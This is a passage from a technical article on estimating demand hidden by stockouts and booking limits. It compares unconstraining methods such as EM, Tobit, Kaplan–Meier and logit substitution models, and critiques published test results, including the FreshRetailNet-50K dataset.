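| Forecaster: Autoformer | 29.0 | 29.9 | 54.6 |
| Pretraining: conservative Q-learning | 27.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Decisions: Pensieve-style controller | 25.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Decisions: Thompson sampling | 31.8 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
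| Correction: conformal calibration | 34.4 | 38.1 | 33.1 |
| Whole system: SPO+ | 54.1 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Whole system: Autopilot | 149.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

Conformal calibration did badly on the image traces, with a regret of 33.1 on the memory trace against 2.4 for the full system. The method chooses a safety margin that would have covered a given share of past forecast errors. Chen and colleagues used a one-sided version, which guards only against forecasts that are too low. If the forecast is 100 and the margin is 20, demand of 150 is recorded as 120, so the recorded error is 20 instead of 50. No recorded error can exceed the margin in force at the time, so the margin can never grow beyond the largest one already tried. A coverage guarantee based on recorded errors therefore doesn't extend to the hidden ones. The conformal version also had no pretraining, but that explains little of the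 gap, since the full system scored 2.7 on the same trace without it.

The results in the rest of the table are more mixed than the paper's summary, in which the full system consistently beats its rivals. With Informer as the forecaster, regret on the trace with extra data was 4.3, lower than the full system's 5.4. The test used the final fifth of each trace, which was less than five hours for the image service.

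The figures are also inconsistent. Because shortages count double, total cost must be between one and two times the total absolute error. On the trace with extra data, Thompson sampling has a mean absolute error of 0.207 and a regret of 11.7, while conformal calibration has 0.046 and 38.1. These figures can't all be right if both runs had the same length and weights. Conformal calibration does worse than the full system on both measures on every trace, so that ranking is more believable than the size of the gap.

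The frozen forecaster also limits what the experiment can show about spiral-down. It was trained on uncensored history and receives censored records only as recent inputs. When Chen and colleagues removed the special penalty for shortages, regret on the memory trace rose only from 2.4 to 3.8. The uncensored history may therefore explain much of why regret stayed low, but a shop that has been selling out for years has no such history.

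### Learning from the sellout flag

A system can avoid the loop by adjusting its stock without estimating demand. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill (2000) adjust an airline's protection levels using only how often certain groups of seats fill up, and prove that the levels converge to the best ones.

A shop could do something similar. If it wants to sell out one day in four, it can raise its order by three units after each sellout and lower it by one after each day without a sellout. These changes balance only when the shop sells out on a quarter of days. If stock has fallen to 50 and the shop sells out every day, its order rises by three units a day until some days end with stock left over. The rule works because the sellout flag is accurate however low the stock is, whereas sales can understate demand when the shop sells out. But the rule only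 sets a stock level and doesn't forecast demand, so the shop can't use it to estimate how much demand it misses on the days it still sells out.

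## How can hidden demand be estimated from the records?

To stop censored records from lowering its orders, a business needs an estimate of the demand it didn't serve. Airlines and hotels call this unconstraining. *A Comparison of Unconstraining Methods to Improve Revenue Management Systems* gives three reasons why hotels find it hard to record refused requests directly. One customer may ask several times. Booking agents confuse people who left because there was no room with people who left because of the price. Many requests arrive through outside websites that pass on only the completed bookings.

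Most businesses therefore have to estimate demand from sales, limits and sellout flags. An invented set of records can show how each method works. Demand is again 50, 100 or 150 units with equal chance, so it averages 100. A shop stocked 60 units on twelve days and 120 on another twelve, choosing the amount by the calendar rather than by expected demand.

| Stock | Days with sales of 50 | Days with sales of 100 | Sellouts |
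|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 120 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Average sales are 73.3 units, so treating sales as demand misses more than a quarter of it.

### Discarding and averaging

Discarding the sellouts leaves twelve days with an average of 66.7, which is even further from the true average demand. With a single stock level, discarding sellouts always gives a lower average than using all the recorded sales, because no day can record higher sales than a sellout day. With several stock levels, the average can be higher or lower. Škurla Babić, Ozmec-Ban and Bajić (2019), in *Evaluation of Unconstraining Methods in Airlines' Revenue Management Systems*, simulated flights with four patterns of demand and four sizes of plane. Discarding sellouts underestimated demand by more than using all the recorded sales for every demand pattern, but by slightly less on the smallest plane.

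The survey *Unconstraining Methods in Revenue Management Systems* (Guo, Xiao and Li, 2012) concludes that discarding censored records works reasonably well if there are only a few of them and the censoring is completely random. The censoring might be random when a fare closes because of a computer fault, but not when it closes because many people wanted it.

The averaging method keeps the sellout days but replaces each day's recorded sales with the in-stock average, unless the recorded sales were already higher. In the example, the eight sellouts at 60 rise to 66.7 and the four at 120 stay at 120, which brings the overall average to 75.6. The method treats a day that sold out early as an ordinary in-stock day, so it is right only if low limits, not unusually high demand, caused the sellouts. Škurla Babić and colleagues got smaller errors by filling in the upper quartile of the uncensored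 records instead of their average, but the choice of percentile is arbitrary.

### Borrowing the shape of the booking curve

Airlines and hotels take bookings over weeks or months, so a flight that closes early still leaves a partial record. Suppose flights that never closed averaged 40 bookings ten days before departure and 60 at departure, and another flight closed ten days before departure when it reached its limit of 50. The booking profile method multiplies the 50 bookings by 60/40 and estimates demand of 75. Pickup detruncation adds the 20 bookings that the open flights gained on average in the last ten days and estimates 70.

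Both methods work only if closed flights fill at the same pace as open ones. This is doubtful, because the flights that the limits left open were probably the less popular ones. If popular flights also fill earlier, the ratio from unpopular flights will be too high for popular ones. Škurla Babić and colleagues warn that the booking profile method sometimes produces very high estimates.

A shop can similarly estimate demand from the time it sells out. If a bakery usually sells 60% of its bread by noon, and today it sold all 60 of its loaves by noon, then demand was probably about 100 loaves.

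### Expectation maximisation

Expectation maximisation (EM) assumes a shape for demand, usually a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. It starts with a guess for m and s, usually the mean and standard deviation of demand on the in-stock days. It uses the guess to estimate average demand on the days that sold out, then recalculates m and s from all the days, and repeats these two steps.

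The expectation step replaces each sellout at limit c with the average demand above that limit:

E[D | D above c] = m + s·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − m)/s.

The fraction φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under the curve to the right of z. It is the λ in Chen and colleagues' estimate of GPU shortages. If m is 100, s is 20 and the limit is 100, then z is 0, φ(z) is 0.399 and 1 − Φ(z) is 0.5, so the filled-in value is 116.

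The maximisation step recalculates m as the average of the in-stock demands and the filled-in values. It then recalculates s from each day's squared distance from the new mean. Demand on a sellout day is still uncertain, so the method adds the variance of demand above the limit to that day's squared distance. That variance is s²(1 + zλ − λ²), calculated with the old m and s. In the same example it is 145, or a standard deviation of 12 units. Without it, the method would treat 116 as an exact observation and underestimate the spread. The two steps repeat until m and s stop changing.

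On the 24 days, EM starts with the in-stock mean of 66.7 and standard deviation of 23.6. The first expectation step fills in 81.4 for the sellouts at 60 and 128.1 for those at 120, which raises the mean to 81.8. EM converges to a mean of 91.8 and a standard deviation of 37.2, compared with true values of 100 and 40.8. This recovers about 70% of the demand missing from the sales figures. A record ten times as long with the same proportions would give the same answer, because the remaining error comes from fitting a bell curve to demand that takes only three values.

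The method assumes that the limit is independent of demand, so demand on days with a limit of 60 must follow the same distribution as demand on days with a limit of 120. Crystal and colleagues state this assumption as a requirement that censored records "appear randomly in the sample", which can't be literally right because busy days sell out more often.

### Projection detruncation

Projection detruncation, which Hopperstad developed at Boeing, also assumes a bell curve and needs the same condition on the limits. It differs in the value it fills in. The user picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and the method replaces a sellout at limit c with the value v for which

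P(D > v) = τ × P(D > c).

When τ is 0.5, v is the median of demand above the limit. If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the limit is 100, v is 113.5. This is slightly below EM's 116 because a few very busy days pull the average above the median. On the 24 days, the method settles at a mean of about 86.

A smaller τ raises the filled-in value, to 116.8 at τ = 0.4 and 120.7 at τ = 0.3. Analysts can lower τ to make their estimates more aggressive, but they can't tell from the censored records which τ is right. Crystal and colleagues add that the method takes more rounds to converge than EM does, and that it is more likely never to converge when τ is below 0.5.

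### Tobit likelihood

Economists approach the same problem by choosing the m and s that make the whole record most probable. An in-stock day with demand D contributes a factor of φ((D − m)/s)/s, the height of the bell curve at D. A sellout at limit c contributes a factor of 1 − Φ((c − m)/s), the chance that demand was at least c. Multiplying the factors for all days gives the Tobit likelihood. EM is one way to find its maximum, so the two methods agree for a bell curve with a fixed mean. The Tobit estimates for the 24 days are therefore also 91.8 and 37.2.

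The likelihood is more flexible because m can vary with the day of the week, the price or the season. This matters for an agent that sets limits from its own forecasts. Suppose demand is higher in December and the agent stocks more then. If an analyst fits one bell curve to the whole year, high limits will coincide with high demand and the condition on limits will fail. If the model's mean also rises in December, the condition can hold again, because the limit no longer adds information about demand beyond what the model already includes.

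In the Tobit exponential smoothing of Pedregal and Trapero, m is a smoothed level that changes from day to day, with a trend and a seasonal pattern if needed. The limit can also change daily, but the analyst must know each day's value. Their hourly version models each hour's sales and applies the limit to the day's running total, so it can use sales from the hours before the stock ran out. In the simulated year described earlier, with a target of meeting all demand on 80% of days, the forecasts' root-mean-square error was 25.0 for ordinary smoothing, 10.9 for the daily Tobit version and 3.9 for the hourly one. The forecasts were too low by an average of 12.0, 1.8 and 0.3 units respectively. Pedregal and Trapero say the method still needs testing on real data from different industries.

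### Extending a single booking curve

As airlines usually apply it, EM uses only each flight's final bookings, so it treats a flight that closed twenty days early like one that closed the day before departure. Crystal and colleagues proposed using the closing date through double exponential smoothing, also called Holt's method. Each day, the method forecasts the flight's cumulative bookings by adding a trend to the current level. Once the actual figure is known, the new level is the forecast plus a fraction α of the forecast error, and the trend changes by a fraction β of that adjustment. The analyst picks the α and β that would have forecast the flight best up to the day it closed, then extends the final trend from there to departure. If a flight closes 30 days early with 25 bookings and a trend of half a booking a day, its estimated demand is 40.

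This method doesn't assume that demand follows a bell curve or need records from other flights, so it works even if every flight closed early. *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining* (Price, Fowkes and Hopman, 2017) observes that popular fares almost always close before departure in peak season, which leaves methods like EM with few complete records. The booking limit can depend on bookings so far, because the method already takes them into account. But the fare's closing must not coincide with a change in the pace of bookings. If an airline closes a cheap fare because a city has just announced a festival, it will lose more bookings than the old trend predicts.

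A straight line also fits badly when bookings speed up or slow down. Kourentzes, Li and Strauss (2017), in *Unconstraining Methods for Revenue Management Systems under Small Demand*, multiply the trend by a constant each period, so the curve flattens if the constant is below one and steepens if it is above one. Price and colleagues fit a flexible curve to daily bookings with Gaussian process regression. For products with only a few bookings, Croston's method estimates the demand rate by dividing the average size of a booking by the average gap between bookings. If single bookings arrive every five days, ten closed days hide about two bookings.

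### Kaplan–Meier

The Kaplan–Meier estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the demand distribution. It goes through the recorded demand levels from lowest to highest. At each level, it takes the days when demand is known to have reached that level and estimates the share on which demand went higher.

Demand was at least 50 on all 24 days in the example. It was exactly 50 on eight days and higher on the other sixteen, so the chance of demand above 50 is 16/24, or 2/3. The next step leaves out the eight days that sold out at 60, because their records don't show whether demand reached 100. Of the eight days when demand is known to have reached 100, four had demand of exactly 100 and four sold out at 120, so demand was above 100 on half of them. The chance of demand above 100 is therefore 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3.

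Both answers are exactly right. In general, if n days are known to have reached a level and demand was exactly at that level on d of them, then

P(D > x) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all recorded demand levels up to x.

A third of days had demand of 120 or more, but the records don't show how much more. Average demand must therefore be at least (50 + 100 + 120)/3, or 90, but the records set no upper limit. This lower bound rules out several of the earlier estimates for these records, including 75.6 from averaging and 86 from projection detruncation. EM's estimate of 91.8 is possible, but it relies on a bell curve to fill in demand above 120.

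Whether the gap matters depends on the order the shop needs to place. If its newsvendor ratio is 0.6, the best order is 100, which can be established from the record. If the ratio is 0.75, the best order lies somewhere in the hidden third. Kumar and Mouchtaki analyse a version that puts all the remaining probability at the highest demand the manager considers possible, so a shop using it with a ratio of 0.75 would order that maximum.

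Van Ryzin and McGill applied a related method, the life table, to airline seats. It groups demand into intervals and counts each sellout as half a flight at risk, because the sellout could fall anywhere within its interval. If n flights reach an interval, d of them have uncensored demand inside it and w sell out inside it, the estimated chance of going beyond the interval is 1 − d/(n − w/2). Crystal and colleagues used twenty intervals and then fitted a bell curve to the results, which gave them a mean but required an assumption about the shape of demand that Kaplan–Meier avoids.

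Like EM, Kaplan–Meier requires the limits to meet a condition that statisticians call independent censoring. The example meets this condition because the shop chose its stock by the calendar. The condition also allows limits to depend on past sales if demand follows the same distribution every day. Kumar and Mouchtaki cite a 2011 result by Huh and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, a shop that keeps adjusting its orders with Kaplan–Meier will eventually learn how much to order. But neither Kaplan–Meier nor EM can correct for limits that follow an unrecorded forecast, which a later section covers.

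### Tests against known demand

Researchers usually test these methods by simulating demand, imposing limits and checking how well each method recovers what the limits hid. *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems* (Weatherford and Pölt, 2002) compared EM, projection detruncation, booking profiles and three simpler methods, and found the first two the most robust. As the censored share rose to 60–80%, their estimates of average demand were 20% to 80% higher than the simpler methods' estimates.

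Weatherford and Pölt also used real bookings from a large US airline and reported that better unconstraining could raise revenue by 2% to 12%. Kourentzes and colleagues quote the gain from that study as 0.5% to 1%. Crystal and colleagues quote 0.5% to 1% for replacing a common industry method with a better one, and 2% to 12% for full flights. The smaller range is therefore a safer guide to what an airline with a working system would gain.

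Crystal and colleagues simulated 100 booking curves for each of three shapes: steady, speeding up and slowing down. Total demand averaged 698 bookings. The table shows the error in estimated average demand, averaged over the three shapes.

| Method | 20% censored | 60% censored | 98% censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.67% | 1.96% | 4.35% |
| Projection detruncation | 0.24% | 1.11% | 3.07% |
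| Life table | 0.17% | 1.19% | 2.81% |
| Double exponential smoothing | 0.10% | 0.33% | 1.29% |
| EM | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.87% |

EM has the lowest average error, but double exponential smoothing did best on two of the three data sets, as the abstract of the journal version, Queenan and colleagues (2007), reports. Smoothing's error was never more than 0.3% when bookings were steady or speeding up. When bookings were slowing down, smoothing projected the fast early pace too far forward, and its error was 3.4% at the highest level of censoring, compared with 0.9% for EM.

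All these errors are small because the test was easy. Price and colleagues repeated it and found that total demand for one of the shapes had a mean of 697 and a standard deviation of only 28. A limit set at the mean would therefore censor half the flights, but the uncorrected average of bookings would be only about 11, or 1.6%, below average demand. Price and colleagues also note that the simulated totals follow a bell curve almost exactly, which is what EM and projection detruncation assume. The test therefore shows that EM works when its assumption is true, but provides little evidence of how well it works when demand is distributed differently.

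A second test by Crystal and colleagues used real booking records from a hotel and casino, which had logged every request, including refused ones, for twelve Friday nights. The researchers resampled these records to create 1,000 booking curves for each of four customer groups. With half the records censored, EM and smoothing both estimated average demand to within 0.84%. With three-quarters censored, the errors were 1.72% for EM and 4.87% for smoothing. Errors in the standard deviation, which the hotel also needs to set its limits, were much larger, at 14.7% and 23.9%.

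They then let the simulated hotel update its limits every ten Fridays. When the hotel started by protecting too few rooms for its best customers, every record for the three most valuable groups was censored and EM couldn't run. If every record is only a lower bound, a higher assumed mean always fits better, so there is no best estimate. The researchers had to raise the protection levels by 10% at a time until at least one record was complete. After that, EM quickly brought revenue above 99% of the best possible. Smoothing raised revenue faster at first but ended just above 98%. Without unconstraining, revenue stayed at its initial 89%.

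### Why the studies disagree about EM

Kourentzes and colleagues didn't test EM because Queenan and colleagues had found that it performed poorly on small samples. But a small sample can mean few records or few bookings in each record. In the working-paper version of that study, Crystal and colleagues warn that EM often does badly with few records. When they kept 100 records and cut average demand to 19 bookings, every method's errors grew, but EM and smoothing remained the most accurate. The accuracy test by Kourentzes and colleagues also used 100 booking curves at a time, with average demand between 6 and 18. EM might have done well there, so its omission isn't evidence against it.

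The simulation is based on about 130,000 booking requests at a car rental company's Heathrow station, where restrictions were in force 30% of the time. The table shows each method's average percentage error for booking curves with more than four bookings before closing and for those with fewer. It also shows the revenue each method lost over 360 days with a fleet of 140 cars, compared with knowing demand in advance. The last three methods use settings fitted jointly to many booking curves for the same product.

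| Method | Error, more than four bookings | Error, fewer bookings | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unconstraining | 37.0% | 84.2% | 16.4% |
| Averaging | 28.8% | 70.5% | not tested |
| Croston, refined | 32.0% | 63.4% | 5.5% |
| Double exponential smoothing | 26.9% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| Smoothing with adjustable trend | 21.0% | 44.8% | 5.8% |

These errors, which look far worse than those of Crystal and colleagues, measure something different. Kourentzes and colleagues measured the error for each booking curve separately, while Crystal and colleagues measured the error in the average of 100 records, where overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A method could estimate that average well and still be badly wrong about individual days, which is a problem for anyone scoring a forecaster day by day.

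A company that forecast from uncorrected, censored sales lost 16.4% of the best possible revenue, more than the 10.7% lost by a company that did no forecasting and accepted every booking in order of arrival. As the simulation ran longer, both smoothing methods earned more revenue even though their average error grew. Their estimates got better for short rentals, which brought in most of the money, and worse for long ones.

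Škurla Babić and colleagues found that the ranking of EM and projection detruncation also depends on which fare classes are counted. Across all five classes, projection detruncation with τ at 0.4 had a total squared error of 1,492, compared with 1,892 for EM. Nearly all of that error came from the cheapest class, where booking limits hid the most demand. The airline doesn't need a forecast for that class, because its booking rule holds back seats only for passengers who pay more. Across the other four classes, EM had the lower total error, at 71 compared with 132 for projection detruncation.

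## How well do these estimates work on real shop data?

When a real shop sells out, its sales records don't include the demand it couldn't meet. If one method estimates that the shop would have sold 80 boxes of strawberries with enough stock and another estimates 120, researchers can't tell from the records which is closer. They can check estimates against the true figure when they simulate demand, but tests on real data have to be indirect. The largest public test of this kind uses FreshRetailNet-50K.

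### Hiding sales that the shop did record

Wang and colleagues built the dataset from the records of Dingdong, an online grocer that promises delivery within 30 minutes from small warehouses, each serving a three-kilometre radius. It contains 50,000 series, each following one product in one store hour by hour between March and June 2024, and covers 863 perishable products and 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. The hourly stockout flags come from the warehouse's stock system, and the data also cover discounts, holidays and weather.

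When a product sells out, a daily sales record gives only a lower bound on that day's demand. If the record flags stockouts by hour, sales equal demand in the hours before the sellout, and only demand in the later hours is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the recorded sales for hours with stock and use a model to estimate demand in the out-of-stock hours from the product's sales in other hours, its discounts, the weather and the calendar.

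To test the models, they hid sales from hours when the product was in stock, imitating the pattern of real stockouts, and had each model estimate the hidden values. They measured error with the WAPE and bias with the WPE. A model that filled every gap with zero would have an error of 100% and a bias of −100%.

| Model | Error (WAPE) | Bias (WPE) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 27.62% | +1.43% |
| DLinear | 29.99% | −12.85% |
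| iTransformer | 33.30% | −20.95% |
| ImputeFormer | 35.65% | −26.16% |
| CSDI | 39.54% | −23.48% |
| GPVAE | 56.08% | +12.02% |
| SAITS | 61.54% | −59.74% |

TimesNet, a neural network designed to find repeating cycles, did best. The grocer's sales have strong cycles, with weekday peaks at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. DLinear, a much simpler model that separates a trend from a seasonal pattern, came second. Five of the seven models filled in too little of the hidden sales. SAITS recovered only about 40%, so a shop using it would still badly underestimate demand.

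### Do better records give better forecasts?

Wang and colleagues then trained models on either raw sales or the filled-in records to predict daily demand for the next seven days. The models also received the actual weather and promotions for those seven days, on the assumption that a shop could know them in advance. The table shows the results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network, with TimesNet filling the gaps.

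| Products | Error, raw sales | Error, filled in | Bias, raw sales | Bias, filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.75% | 29.02% | −7.37% | +2.58% |
| High sellers | 27.95% | 23.03% | −11.46% | +0.87% |
| Low sellers | 37.04% | 37.33% | −1.72% | +7.78% |

All of the improvement came from products that sell well. For low sellers, filling in the gaps left the error almost unchanged and turned a small underestimate into a larger overestimate. When DLinear made the forecasts instead, the bias for low sellers went from −1.03% to +12.37%. Slow products have no sales in most hours even when they are in stock, so it is hard to estimate how much they would have sold in a few missing hours.

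It is also hard to tell from the forecasts which method fills gaps best. ImputeFormer missed a quarter of the hidden sales in the earlier test, yet forecasts trained on its output had an error of 29.54%, only half a point worse than with TimesNet. DLinear was second best at filling gaps, but its forecasts had the highest error of the four methods compared, 29.71%.

One reason may be that Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts only in periods without a stockout, so mistakes in the filled-in hours affected the score only indirectly. This kind of scoring also favours low forecasts, as shown earlier, so the true bias of the forecasts trained on raw sales was probably worse than −7.37%. Forecasts that were right about demand overall would look slightly too high in this test, so the +2.58% may not be a fault.

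### How far the test can be trusted

Unlike in a real stockout, the shop had enough stock to get through the hidden hours. Suppose again that daily demand is 50, 100 or 150 units and that stock is 120. Demand averages 75 on the days without a sellout. If researchers hid some of those days, a method that filled every gap with 75 would show no bias. But on the days that really sold out, demand was 150, twice what the method would fill in.

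Hourly data reduce this problem, because a model can use heavy morning sales to infer that the afternoon would have been busy too. It can also use discounts and rain. But the model still has to learn how mornings relate to afternoons from days when the stock lasted, and data from those days can't show whether the same relationship holds on the busiest days.

A stricter test would impose a lower stock limit on well-stocked days and hide every hour after sales reached that limit. Busy days would then lose more hours than quiet ones, as they do in a real shop. The test by Pedregal and colleagues on hobby goods in Wisconsin used limits this way. But no such test can include a day with higher demand than the shop's busiest well-stocked day.

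Wang and colleagues also propose a check that needs no hidden hours. For each product in each store, they calculate the correlation between the share of time it was out of stock and its estimated demand. They average these correlations, giving more weight to products that sell more, and treat zero as the ideal. Using raw sales as the demand estimate gives −0.57, because running out lowers sales. TimesNet comes closest to zero, at 0.07.

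Zero is the wrong target when high demand causes stockouts, and Wang and colleagues report that this happens during discounts. In the example with stock of 120, the correlation between true demand and sellouts is 0.87. A method that estimated demand at 75 units on every sellout day would score exactly zero, although the shop sold 120 units on each of those days. The correct correlation also depends on why the stock ran out, since a late delivery can empty the shelves on a quiet day. The check is enough to reject a method like SAITS, whose score of −0.50 is barely better than that of raw sales, but not to rank a score of 0.07 above one of 0.3.

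*SCOPE* (2026) uses the dataset, along with records from the retailer JD.com, to evaluate a system that makes several supply-chain decisions together. Such a test requires a demand figure for every period, including those when the real store had sold out, so its results depend partly on how the testers estimate the missing demand.

*TemporalBench* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents built on language models. In one task, the agent gets 480 past values from a series labelled "sales_censored" and has to predict the next 112. It also gets information on discounts, holidays, weather and the time of day, but not on stockouts. An agent that correctly predicted demand during a stockout would be marked down for it. Another question is whether sales peaks are higher, relative to the median, when discounts are deep. Stockouts during discounts cut off some of those peaks, so the correct answer could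 be different for sales and for demand.

### When customers buy something else

The models tested on FreshRetailNet-50K estimate the missing demand for each product separately and treat sales in stocked hours as true demand. But Wang and colleagues describe the grocer's products as highly substitutable, so some of those sales probably came from customers whose first choice had sold out.

Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012), in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, cite estimates that 15% to 55% of airline demand moves to another of the airline's products when the first choice is unavailable. The figure they cite for shops is 45% across eight product categories. They show how ignoring this leads to double counting. If a fare was open for 10 days of a 30-day month and took 20 bookings, a common rule of thumb estimates demand of 60. But some of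 those 20 passengers may have wanted another fare that was closed, and the airline will count them again if it also estimates the missing demand for that fare.

Correcting for this requires a model of how people choose. Vulcano and colleagues use the multinomial logit model, which assigns each product a weight based on its attractiveness and assigns leaving without buying a weight of 1. The chance that a customer picks an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options.

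Suppose 100 people visit a bakery where white bread has a weight of 2, and brown bread and leaving without buying each have a weight of 1. With both breads in stock, 50 people buy white, 25 buy brown and 25 leave. With no white bread, 50 buy brown and 50 leave, so the bakery records 50 brown loaves sold. Given the weights, the model can use this figure to calculate a demand of 50 for white bread and 25 for brown, with 25 sales lost.

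In practice, the weights are unknown too. Vulcano and colleagues estimate them with a version of EM. It starts with weights based on raw sales and uses them to split each product's sales into first choices and substitutes. It also estimates how many people wanted each unavailable product. It then recalculates the weights from the estimated first choices and repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

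This method can't determine how many people left without buying. Weights of 4 and 2 with fewer visitors fit the bakery's sales as well as weights of 1 and 0.5 with more visitors. The seller has to supply its market share, the fraction of potential customers who would buy from it if everything were in stock, and its estimate of those lost customers depends on that figure.

| Assumed market share | Estimated demand for white bread on the day it was unavailable |
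|---|---|
| 86% | 43 |
| 75% | 50 |
| 60% | 60 |

The logit model also assumes that when a product is unavailable, its customers divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' weights. Vulcano and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unrealistic. For example, someone who wanted a 7 a.m. flight is unlikely to treat the 7 p.m. flight as just another alternative.

### When nobody knows what sold out first

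Vulcano and colleagues assume that each product was either available or unavailable for a whole period. But a vending machine may provide only the stock after one refill and the stock before the next, which doesn't show when a product sold out. The timing matters because a product that sold out early changed the choices of many later customers, while one that sold out just before the refill changed almost none. *Estimation of Consumer Demand with Stock-Out Based Substitution* (Anupindi, Dada and Gupta, 1998) studies this problem using vending machine data.

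Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, give an example with eight customers and a machine that stocks three products. The machine starts with 2, 3 and 2 units and sells 2, 1 and 2, so three customers bought nothing. The purchases and departures could have happened in 1,680 sequences, each with its own probability, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of customers. They say some earlier EM methods could do the exact calculation only when two or three products sold out per period, while others relied on sampling possible sequences.

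Their October 2026 method avoids listing the histories. It replaces the single queue of customers with an independent stream of buyers for each product, arriving at a rate equal to the product's weight θ, and another stream, with a rate of 1, for people who leave. Once a product sells out, later arrivals in its stream don't count. Under the logit model, the order of the remaining events has exactly the same probabilities as the order of customers' choices in the original queue.

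Because the streams are independent, the probability of the machine's record after the streams have run for a time t is a simple product. In the example it is

P(N₀ = 3) × P(N₂ = 1) × P(N₁ ≥ 2) × P(N₃ ≥ 2).

N₀ is the number of people who left, and N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of arrivals in the three products' streams. Each count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent arrivals, with a mean equal to its rate times t. Products 1 and 3 sold out, so their sales are treated as lower bounds on N₁ and N₃, as in the Tobit likelihood.

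The time t is unknown, so the method integrates this product over all values of t. The result is the average time the streams spend in exactly this state. Multiplying it by 1 + θ₂, the rate at which the next event ends the state, gives the probability of the record. Each period needs only this one integral, however many products there are. The fitted weights are the ones that make all the periods' records most probable.

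Wang, Jiang and Chen compared the method with three others on simulated sales. The table shows the typical error in the estimated weights for ten products over 500 periods, with an average of 50 customers per period. The columns give the share of products that sold out per period and whether the method was given the number of customers who came.

| Method | 25% sold out, customers counted | 50% sold out, customers counted | 25% sold out, not counted | 50% sold out, not counted |
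|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring substitution | 14.0% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 30.9% |
| Sampling purchase histories | 3.1% | 3.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Sampling the order of sellouts | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40.4% | 42.2% |
| Exact likelihood | 3.1% | 3.5% | 18.6% | 16.7% |

When the customers were counted, the exact method was hardly more accurate than sampling purchase histories, but it took about a second instead of six to ten minutes. Ignoring substitution gave much larger errors, and more data barely reduced them.

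The results without a customer count are less favourable. The method that ignores substitution needs the average number of customers, so the researchers supplied that number. It then beat the exact method in 10 of the 12 settings where a quarter of products sold out. In most of those settings, then, having the customer count helped more than modelling substitution. Wang, Jiang and Chen report that their method has less than half the error of sampling the order of sellouts. That summary is fair for the settings where half the products sold out, but where a quarter did, sampling was more accurate in 4 of the 12.

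Much of the problem disappears with many products. With 1,000 products, 500 periods and a quarter of the products selling out, the error was 3.8% without a customer count and 3.7% with one. The method also handled 2,000 products over 2,000 periods in less than ten minutes. Wang, Jiang and Chen prove that, under their model, sales of two or more products are enough to separate the number of customers from the products' weights. Vulcano and colleagues need an outside market share because they let the average number of customers differ freely between periods, whereas the new method assumes it stays the same. That assumption fails for a shop that is busier on Saturdays, so the new method would need a customer count there.

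All of these tests simulate customers who follow the logit model, so they don't show how accurate the method would be in a real shop. The method also requires accurate stock counts, which many shops don't have.

### When the stock record is wrong

Vulcano and colleagues cite a study of 370,000 inventory records at a large US retailer, which found that 65% were inaccurate, with errors of around 35% of the stock on the shelf. Theft, damage and misplaced goods can leave a shop with less to sell than its computer shows. *Demand Estimation from Censored Observations with Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (Mersereau, 2015) examines how such errors affect demand estimates. Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that firms know how much stock they have.

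Even a small error in stock records can make the methods described in the previous section fail. In the 24-day example there, the shop stocked 60 or 120 units and true demand averaged 100. If two units go missing unnoticed each morning, the shop sells only 58 or 118 units on its busiest days, and its computer still shows two in stock. Every sellout then looks like an ordinary day with demand of 58 or 118. EM, Tobit and Kaplan–Meier have no censored days to correct, so all three estimate average demand as average sales, which is 72.3 units.

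Errors can also go in the other direction. If the shop has more stock than the record shows, a day when sales equal the recorded stock will look like a sellout, and the methods will raise a demand figure that was already correct.

Steeneck, Eng-Larsson and Jauffred (2022), in *Estimating Lost Sales for Substitutable Products with Uncertain On-Shelf Availability*, account for both substitution and unreliable stock records. Their model estimates the probability that each product was really on the shelf and feeds those probabilities into a logit model of customers' choices. For one product category at a major US retailer, they estimated lost sales of about 3.0%, compared with 0.2% when they assumed the inventory record was correct. Nobody knows the true figure, but an estimate of hidden demand can change fifteenfold depending on whether the analyst trusts the stock record.

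### Guessing sellouts from low sales

Some datasets have no stock records at all. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, faced this problem when they tested a language model that writes inventory rules as computer code. They used the Dunnhumby Complete Journey dataset, which has 2.6 million transactions from 582 stores but no reliable daily stock levels, and reconstructed demand in four steps:

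- They selected 30 products, each with a 395-day record in which fewer than 20% of days had no sales.
- They estimated the sales to expect each day from the median of recent days with sales, and raised this figure if the product was on display, advertised or discounted.
- They flagged a day as a possible sellout if sales were zero when they expected substantial sales, or unusually low compared with that expectation.
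- They fitted a censored Poisson model, which treats sales on flagged days as a lower bound, and replaced those sales with the average demand the model predicts above the bound.

This procedure can find a day when the shelf was nearly empty from the start, but it will miss many sellouts caused by high demand. It would not flag the bakery's Friday sellout, because sales were high that day. It would also never flag a product that sells out at 50 every day, because its recent median would be 50. Huang and colleagues also combined each product's sales into one daily total across all stores, so a sellout in one store might barely change that total.

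The procedure can also remove quiet days that were real. If a product usually sells 50 units and only 10 customers want it one day, the rule may flag that day. The Poisson model would then replace the 10 with about 50, because demand with a mean of 50 is almost always above 10. The reconstructed series would be steadier than real demand and easier to plan for.

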